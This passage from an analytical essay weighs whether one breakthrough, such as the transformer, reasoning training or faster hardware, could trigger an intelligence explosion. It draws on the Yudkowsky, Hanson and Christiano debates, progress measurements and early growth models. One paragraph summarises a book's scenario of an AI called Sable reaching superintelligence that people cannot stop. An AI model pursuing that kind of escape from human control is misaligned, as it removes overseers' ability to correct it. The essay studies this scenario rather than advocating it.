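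He also listed several ways the process could begin, only the first of which involves a single great insight. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough that let the AI understand and redesign more of itself. A collection of self-modifying programs might by chance produce a run of improvements that didn't level off. Or someone with money might run existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

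Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One insight often leads to others, but nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful. Even a great insight into intelligence would start a loop only if it produced an AI that could find the next insights. Yudkowsky expected a jump when AI systems became able to do AI theory.

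### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks under a University of Chicago stadium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The key number is the multiplication factor k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

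On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod in small steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

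When k is below 1, each neutron from an outside source leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.9994 the total is about 1,700, and the neutron level settles. At k = 1.0006, only about a tenth of one percent higher, the sum has no limit and the chain reaction grows until something stops it.

Most of Yudkowsky's figures hold up. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. About 0.6% of the neutrons appear late, with an average delay of some 13 seconds, so an average generation lasts about 0.08 seconds and a doubling takes roughly a minute and a half, close to the two minutes observed. He added that if k had reached 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a doubling time of about one second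 is more likely, though either speed would have been too fast for anyone to react in time.

Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing that AI must behave like uranium. The example shows that a small change in a design can greatly change what a feedback loop does. In that sense, pulling the control rod out the last foot triggered the self-sustaining reaction, although the 57 layers of bricks had already brought the pile close to it.

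There was also warning before the pile became self-sustaining. As k rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, each outside neutron produces 10, then 100, then 1,000 neutrons in all. In AI research, the outside neutrons correspond to improvements that people make. Before an AI could sustain its own progress, people would see it multiplying the effect of their work. The length of that warning depends on how fast k is rising, and we can't infer that speed for AI from the pile.

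This became the central issue in a later dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes both. Christiano wrote that AI that is only modestly good at improving itself will arrive before AI that is very good at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month before, and that a feedback loop with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001. Both can be right about the mathematics, but they disagree about how long AI would be useful to researchers while still needing them.

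### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains over around five million years. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that if each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort, the fossil record should show progress slowing.

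He supported this with an argument about energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little benefit, evolution would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew over human evolution instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

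Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. The blog essay compares this with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers want useful systems, so they will constantly look for easy improvements.

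Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear engineering. He accepted that generality should grow somewhat differently when developers aim for it directly. This weakens the comparison between human evolution and AI development a good deal, since the human leap may have been so large because evolution wasn't selecting for generality.

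It is also unclear how much of the leap came from better individual brains. People are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets them pass on what they learn. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which reviews the arguments for a sudden jump, questions whether superior individual intelligence explains human success. If culture explains most of it, the leap came from crossing a threshold once, and a larger or better brain might not produce another leap.

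Yudkowsky had considered this objection at length. Chimpanzees with perfect communication would probably still never understand linear algebra, so brains matter too. People may also be only just over the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they cannot copy a whole skill from one head to another as AI systems might. But the first 1% of knowledge-sharing could have been worth more than the other 99% would be. Because brains and knowledge-sharing are both necessary, taking away either one removes most of the result, so nobody can divide the credit neatly between them.

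The human case is even weaker evidence for a single insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky himself guessed that a cascade of improvements set humans apart, with better modelling of other minds leading to language, politics and stronger pressure to outwit rivals.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson, by contrast, regards intelligence as the average of a great many mental abilities, each of which depends on its own well-developed parts. In his view, a system that is good at most things needs thousands of good parts, and an engineer could not improve them all in one place. He has compared the lone AI project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and expects to build it in his own workshop.

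He finds the same pattern in business. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he pointed out that an innovation can give a firm a huge advantage in one industry without letting it beat every other firm in the world. Google's software advances helped it greatly but were small next to the world economy. He expects an insight into one part of intelligence to have similarly limited effects.

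Hanson also argues from the sizes of past innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress is not "lumpy" in any field when measured by citations. Most innovation consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. If AI research is like other research, a single discovery that provides most of the remaining progress would be a very rare event.

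Citations are an imperfect measure of a discovery's effect on progress. They count how many researchers used a paper, and a discovery could double the speed of AI progress while attracting only an ordinary number of citations. The figures also do not establish whether intelligence is an exception to the pattern that large jumps are rare. That pattern is still a sensible starting point, and Yudkowsky needs to explain why AI should differ.

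Hanson's other argument is that innovations spread. A firm that improves its software usually sells access to it, which brings in money and lets others build on the improvement. A project that keeps everything secret loses that income, while the rest of the world keeps innovating with feedback loops of its own. A project with, say, a thousandth of the world's research capacity would have to become about a thousand times as productive as the average to match everyone else combined.

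Yudkowsky answered that knowledge does not always spread. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%, because China was importing knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further behind. He expected AI projects to keep secrets, and he thought their designs might differ too much for them to trade improvements. He accepted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing, and said this inclined him to take Hanson's scenario more seriously.

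How far improvements spread determines who benefits from an insight but has less bearing on whether the insight causes an explosion. If every laboratory learned the key to intelligence within a month of its discovery, no project would pull far ahead, but the discovery could still start a worldwide intelligence explosion. Hanson's claim that progress consists of many small steps is the part of his case that counts against a single trigger.

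### A secret ingredient, a missing part or a threshold

People who expect a sudden jump often conflate several reasons for expecting it. The wiki article *Missing gear for intelligence* separates these reasons and cites passages by Yudkowsky that support different conclusions.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that machines cannot be truly intelligent without one large idea. Yudkowsky's examples of such breakthroughs are the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first that could fly at all, and the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence might be simple enough to depend on a single idea, including the relatively short time evolution took to find it. But it objects that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps were still rare.

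Christiano argues that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Aeroplanes fit this fairly well, since the Wrights had flown gliders for years and their first powered flight covered only 120 feet. The atomic bomb is a better case for Yudkowsky. AI Impacts agrees that it brought a sudden jump in explosive power for its weight, but finds no obvious jump in destruction per dollar.

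If a secret ingredient exists, it is the best candidate for a real trigger, because it would contribute a large share of the necessary progress by itself.

The one insight might only supply a small missing part. A machine missing only one gear may not work at all, and the gear need not be complex or expensive. One argument for this version is that von Neumann's brain must have had almost the same design as an ordinary professor's, so a few small adjustments might make an enormous difference to an AI. But von Neumann's brain also had everything that evolution had already built into human brains.

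Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution cannot leave out a gear in this way, because every ancestor had to work well enough to survive. Engineers, however, often build things that fail until somebody fixes the last fault. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example also applies here. A well-funded field with many researchers leaves few easy fixes undiscovered for long. He dismissed the program AlphaGo's sudden advance in the game of Go as a case where too few people had been interested to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected fewer such surprises once companies were spending trillions of dollars on AI.

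If an AI system lacked only one component, finding it might start an intelligence explosion the same day. But a rival would probably have found the same component soon afterwards, and most of the credit would belong to the people who had built the rest of the system.

An AI can cross a threshold of usefulness without any new component. The blog essay describes a hypothetical AI whose ability triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 on some scale results in a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The AI's ability grew at the same rate in both years, and the invention that took it past the threshold might be no more remarkable than the previous one.

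AI Impacts offers a counterargument about guns. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. The argument works only if people know roughly where the threshold is. The wiki article raises this doubt, which is serious for AI because nobody knows what level of ability would let an AI take over research.

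A threshold is also less likely to be sharp if AI can do part of the work. The blog essay gives the example of some laboratories where interns do much of the research while a professor solves the hardest problems. AI could likewise take on a growing share of research, so that human labour per discovery falls towards zero. Going from a tiny amount of human help to none would then make little difference.

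### A new paradigm after language models

*Foom & Doom* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, revives the idea that superintelligence depends on a single missing insight. Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might work in machines, thinks that large language models will not lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different, undiscovered approach with a fairly simple core, like the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He guesses that once this approach does anything that looks impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

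In his account, the jump would be sharp even if the AI never rewrote itself, because the insight would directly supply most of the ability. The main evidence for this view is the brain, which learns a very wide range of skills from far less data than a language model needs. This shows a better learning method exists. It is much weaker evidence that researchers will get from a disappointing version to a superhuman one in so few steps, since the gap could contain many of the small improvements Hanson describes.

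One reply to Byrnes is that language models may reach superintelligence first. Another is that AI systems will discover the new approach themselves, making it a product of the feedback loop. Byrnes expects language models to help, but only as other research tools have. Who is right depends on how much of the discovery AI does. If automated researchers had already made the search ten times faster, the insight would strengthen an acceleration already well under way.

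Yudkowsky's story has moved away from the small team. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In their fictional example, a large company trains an AI called Sable on a vast number of chips. Sable has a few new features but grows out of existing language models, and no one designs its mind by hand. Reviewers including Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book relied on a sudden leap in ability without properly arguing for it. The claim that one insight would set off an explosion depends on such a leap, but the book's warning strictly doesn't, because a slow process could also end with AI that people cannot stop.

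### How the predictions have fared

Hanson's forecast that AI was probably at least a century away looks poor now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. His view that intelligence consists of thousands of separate parts also looks weak, because a single training method produces language models that can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, without a team building each ability separately. He was more accurate about how the technology would spread. Several companies sell systems of similar ability, ideas pass between them quickly, and no project has moved far ahead of the rest of the world.

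Yudkowsky was right that general learning methods could be powerful and that some abilities would arrive suddenly. He was less successful at predicting who would build such systems. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticised his apparent belief that a small organisation could beat Google or the American defence department to human-level AI, and the leading systems have since come from companies with enormous computing resources. He had also dismissed attempts to predict AI from hardware trends as pointless, though in 2013 he allowed that a rich group might start an intelligence explosion by adding computing power.

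Events have also happened in a different order from Yudkowsky's example. In his 2013 scenario, an AI rapidly improved itself, then became able to predict the structure of proteins and used this ability to build molecular machines. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, made its major advance in predicting protein structure in 2020, with no intelligence explosion before or after it.

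Christiano was right that AI would be moderately useful to researchers before it could replace them. He also expected serious progress to come with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which Yudkowsky doubted, and investment has reached that level. Christiano's most precise prediction, that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, is still open because neither has happened.

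Yudkowsky and Christiano made one bet, on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. The result favors Yudkowsky only modestly, because his probability was about twice Christiano's and both had expected AI to fall short.

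Most of the record is consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views, since Yudkowsky also expected progress to look steady until shortly before the end. The blog essay compares the situation to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. There have been a few cliffs before, and another may be just out of sight, but someone who predicts one in the next mile needs evidence for it. An undiscovered key to intelligence would be such a cliff, and so far the argument for it rests mainly on the human brain.

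## The transformer and reasoning training as test cases

Two recent breakthroughs make it possible to test this question on AI itself. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the basis of today's language models. Reasoning training, which OpenAI brought to the public in September 2024, teaches such models to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither has set off an intelligence explosion so far, but people have measured what each added and how fast AI improved afterwards.

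### What the transformer changed

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Before 2017, the leading models were mostly recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory, so it tends to lose details from far back. It also has to finish processing each word before it can start the next. This leaves most of a modern AI chip's capacity unused, because the chip is fast only when it does thousands of calculations at once.

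A transformer has direct access to all the earlier words in a passage. For each word, it calculates how relevant every earlier word is and combines information from them, weighted by relevance, in an operation called attention. In "she put the kettle down because it was hot", the network can link "it" to "kettle" in a single step. During training it does this for every word of a passage at the same time, so developers can use far more chips effectively.

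The transformer depended heavily on previous advances. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for translation since 2014, and the Google team's change was to remove the recurrent part. The design also relied on chips built for parallel calculation and on earlier methods for training networks with many layers. People developed the transformer without significant help from AI.

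### Two years of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the transformer's value from the published record. The team, from the research institute Epoch AI and two universities, collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well each model predicted standard test texts, including Wikipedia articles. The measure is the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. They started from a known formula:

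L = E + a/N^u + b/D^v

Here L is the loss, N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable, and the other letters are constants. To represent improving methods, the team multiplied the last two terms by factors that shrink every year. The faster these factors have to shrink to fit the data, the faster methods have improved.

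"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over about a decade, that rate implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. Developers increased the compute they used about a million-fold over the same period, so larger models and more data explain most of the improvement in performance.

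For the transformer, the team added one more factor, which lowers the reducible part of the loss by a fixed percentage, with a best estimate of 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, an older design would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to match the transformer (the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7). At the field's usual pace, this was nearly two years of progress.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress sped up permanently at some point between 2016 and 2020. The estimated pace was faster after every date they tried, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had. By these estimates, the transformer moved the field forward by two years but had no clear effect on the pace of progress afterwards.

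The method partly determines that answer by using the same extra factor for models of every size. As a result, the transformer's advantage hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6-fold for a model trained with 10^22 calculations to 7.2-fold for one trained with a thousand times as many. Ho and colleagues warned that the benefit of a real innovation might depend on scale.

The overall rate is also in doubt. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, one of the study's researchers acknowledges that the study treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected. Other published estimates also give a three- or fourfold saving each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, dismisses this agreement as a coincidence because some of the figures are for the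 cost of training a model and others for the cost of running one.

### Searching for the missing gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They began with ablation on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. Ablation means removing one improvement from a working model and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

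Most of the improvements were minor. The largest was a better arrangement of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters cut it by a factor of 1.7, and a better way of marking word order cut it by a factor of 1.4. Changing how the size of each adjustment varied during training made almost no difference.

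The separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, should multiply to a 21.7-fold saving. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM directly, they found only a 7.9-fold saving. They liken the discrepancy to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so anyone judging from this test would give the new engine too much credit. Claims that AI progress would collapse without some famous invention can exaggerate that invention's contribution in the same way.

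Published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained. The team therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured how quickly each improved with compute. The LSTM's reducible loss, which is the loss above the minimum any model could reach, fell in proportion to C^−0.067, and the transformer's fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is the training compute.

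The small difference between these exponents has a large effect on compute requirements. Halving the reducible loss takes about 30,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. A transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the advantage came from the original design.

### How one invention can be both small and large

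Suppose an old method and a new one make the same number of errors with one unit of compute. The old method halves its errors each time compute grows 1,000-fold, while the new one does so each time compute grows 100-fold.

| Errors compared with the start | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 1 | none |
| half | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold |
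| a quarter | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| an eighth | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who tries the new method on the smallest model finds no benefit. Years later, a company uses the same method, without any improvements, to train a model with a million units of compute and saves a factor of 1,000.

In the experiments, the transformer's compute saving grew from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a saving of about 77-fold at the compute levels developers used in 2017. At 2023 levels, they estimate 352-fold, even for an early version of the transformer.

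Another innovation became more valuable with scale. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this saved a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. The other improvements the team counted add only a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of this total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

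The weak point is the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower, the total would be 485-fold; if it were 25% wider, the total would be 35,860-fold. Researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments might also understate the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and transformers gain most on long texts.

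The Gradient Updates post suggests that better data accounts for most of the progress in AI software, since developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often machine-written text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. If data matters more than their total implies, the transformer accounts for a smaller share of the progress, and much of the rest came from a long series of small improvements in collecting and cleaning text.

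If the extrapolation is roughly right, though, two ideas supplied most of the decade's gains, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of many small advances. But the transformer's benefits arrived over several years, as developers bought more chips, so a large innovation can still produce the gradual change that Christiano expects.

An invention whose benefits grow with compute is also a poor candidate for a trigger. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer would have given developers only the efficiency gain available at that scale. Its later gains depended on growth in compute, which is an outside input, and self-sustaining acceleration by definition can't depend on outside inputs.

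Algorithmic efficiency can appear to grow even when the algorithm stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same modern design, in which only part of the network runs for each word. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

This affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which determines whether automated research would accelerate. Most of them include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than research, so they could be too high. The Gradient Updates post makes this point, but also argues that software has improved faster than those estimates assume, which would raise r. It concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible.

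Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation of this type may look modest, or even harmful, on a small model. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run millions of small experiments and still reject the next transformer.

### What reasoning training changed

An ordinary language model tends to answer at once, and it does about the same amount of calculation for each word of the answer, however hard the question is. By 2022 researchers knew that such models did better when prompted to write out their steps. Reasoning training builds this into the model through reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Developers give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful reasoning more likely. It learns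 to try several approaches, check its results and go back when something goes wrong.

The method also gave developers a new way to use compute, since a model that thinks for longer often answers better. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer cost much more.

Reasoning training contains a small feedback loop. A better model makes better attempts at problems, and it is then trained on those attempts. But a model learns little from problems that it always solves or never solves, so the loop stalls without new problems at the right level. People supply those problems and the chips used for training.

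The Gradient Updates post argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2 and became important only at around the level of GPT-4. If that is right, someone could have had the idea years earlier without being able to show that it worked, and much of the improvement that people credit to the breakthrough came from the growth of pretrained models.

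### One rise in speed or a continuing one

If a breakthrough triggers an intelligence explosion, progress should keep getting faster afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, allows a rough check. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI analysed models released up to December 2025 and found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

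Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by fitting eight types of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Some of the curves accelerate forever, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. The reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But some of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test could not rule out that the rate of progress was still rising.

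The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The acceleration may have been much weaker in other areas.

A later update, with data from 1 September 2026, makes continued acceleration look less likely. Epoch AI puts the trend for reasoning models at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 eleven months later, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

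The line, extended to early September 2026, gives a score between 165 and 166, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. So far, the index shows neither a takeoff nor a slowdown, although Epoch AI thought in May 2025 that the gains from reasoning models could slow within a year, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds*.

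The same figures cast doubt on how much of the faster pace was due to reasoning training. In the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the best score rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, models without reasoning training gained about 11 points, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, nearly matching the faster pace. The earlier average of 6 points a year is low mainly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals.

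This would also explain why the first analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. But the evidence is noisy. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large and expensive.

Growth in compute makes the cause still harder to identify. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that training compute for notable models grows about fourfold each year. If performance improves by a similar amount with each fourfold increase in compute, steady spending growth of this kind could produce a straight line on the index without any feedback from AI.

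Reasoning training may have raised the rate of progress partly by giving developers something new to spend money on. It started as a very small share of the budget, so they could increase spending on it tenfold several times before straining the total budget. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from training done after pretraining. If that is correct, larger pretraining runs cannot explain OpenAI's progress in this period, but a rapid increase in compute for reinforcement learning still could. Laboratories publish too little about this spending for outsiders to tell how much of the progress came from the method itself and how much from the added spending.

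I think the rate rose once, with reasoning training as one of several causes. The steady line does not rule out acceleration, because the size of a point depends on how Epoch AI constructs the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 115 to 130.

Progress inside a laboratory could also speed up before released models show it. According to the website Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. AI's growing share of the research there could be one reason for the increase. Even so, two years of public results do not show the continuing acceleration that would be expected if reasoning training had started a self-sustaining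 loop.

### Measuring a breakthrough in years

Comparing such breakthroughs with jumps in older technologies helps show how unusual they are. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous pace. In 2007, for example, computer chess gained a little over five years of progress at once. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. When AI Impacts reviewed arguments about sudden AI progress, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases. It excludes measures that start at zero, such as the number of scooters, because the first one would count as an infinite advance.

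Reasoning training amounted to far less than ten years of progress. On Epoch AI's two trend lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above older models in September 2024, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate of about 6 points a year.

The transformer is harder to place. It could be an ordinary good idea or one of the rare great jumps, depending on which of two studies is closer to the truth. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, it was worth less than two years of progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, all the other improvements raised compute efficiency about 9.5-fold over eleven years, or 23% a year. At that pace, the transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute would have taken about 21 years.

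The larger figure, if correct, would make another large jump in AI more plausible. AI Impacts wrote that it would expect more discontinuities in AI if recent progress had included a substantial one on a measure that people were already working to improve. A 21-year jump in text prediction would qualify, because researchers had been trying to predict text more accurately for decades.

An intelligence explosion could also begin without any jump in the record, because, as AI Impacts notes, each step in a feedback loop would be only slightly faster than the last. The atomic bomb, by contrast, brought a jump in explosive power for its weight but didn't start a lasting feedback loop. Within about fifteen years, hydrogen bombs had raised this power more than a thousandfold again, partly because a fission bomb could ignite them. Progress then stopped close to a physical limit. Physicists had to design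 each of these weapons, since greater explosive power doesn't make a bomb able to design a better one.

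## Faster computing hardware

Computers already help engineers design better computers. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, a better chip would also let the industry run more of them, or run them faster. Several early writers expected an intelligence explosion to happen this way, and we can use their models to check whether a leap in computing power could trigger one.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

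Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out one of the first such models. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

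2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place.

Solomonoff's own equations also include human researchers and money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

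dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

In the first equation, the same budget adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. The constant 0.173 makes the cost halve every four years when c is 1. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.6 years if one year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, an artificial community as large as the human one. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

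Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price of ten thousand to fall to $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. He thought the scientific community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, though he didn't take the infinity literally.

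In both versions, the acceleration starts when AI systems begin doing the research, so a leap in hardware has a different effect before and after that point. Suppose a new kind of chip made computers eight times as fast overnight. If people still did all the research, the field would gain three doublings, or six years of progress, and would then go on doubling every two years. If AI researchers already ran on the chips, their next doubling would take three months, and the series of doublings would end after six months instead of four years. The new chip would bring the explosion forward, but only because AI researchers already existed.

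Solomonoff also thought hardware would probably not hold AI back. He called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck, and guessed it might take from one to fifty years.

### How much faster each generation has to be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how far the assumptions could be weakened before the singularity disappeared. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, a better sorting method might halve the calculations a task needs, and a better circuit might fit twice as many components into the same space. Under this assumption, computing power grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity if computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed.

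Moravec admitted that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When he instead assumed that computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential. To his surprise, he still got a singularity when he assumed that it grows with the square of knowledge. That could happen if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

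Ord restates the result in terms of generations of machines. Suppose again that the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and that later generations need proportionally less time as they get faster.

| Generation | Speed doubles each time | Speed grows as the square of the generation number | Speed grows in step with the generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
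| 2nd | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3rd | 6 months | 2.7 months | 8 months |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 7.3 days | 2.4 months |
| All generations together | 4 years | 3.3 years | no finite total |

In the middle case, the 21st generation is only about 10% faster than the 20th, and the gains keep shrinking, but infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Moravec found that the threshold lies only slightly above the last column. So a hardware loop doesn't need spectacular inventions, but the time per generation must keep shrinking towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

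Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at the boundary more closely and found equations whose solutions grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity at a finite date. One is

dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x)

Its solution is a double exponential, which means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

### Kurzweil's acceleration without a trigger

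The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this milder kind of growth fitted history better. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his account, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had continued through five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one approached its limits, another replaced it.

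If Kurzweil is right, even the transistor only continued an acceleration that began with mechanical devices. He saw computing as one case of a general pattern in which people use each technology to build the next. In this account, no invention is special, and growth becomes enormous but never infinite.

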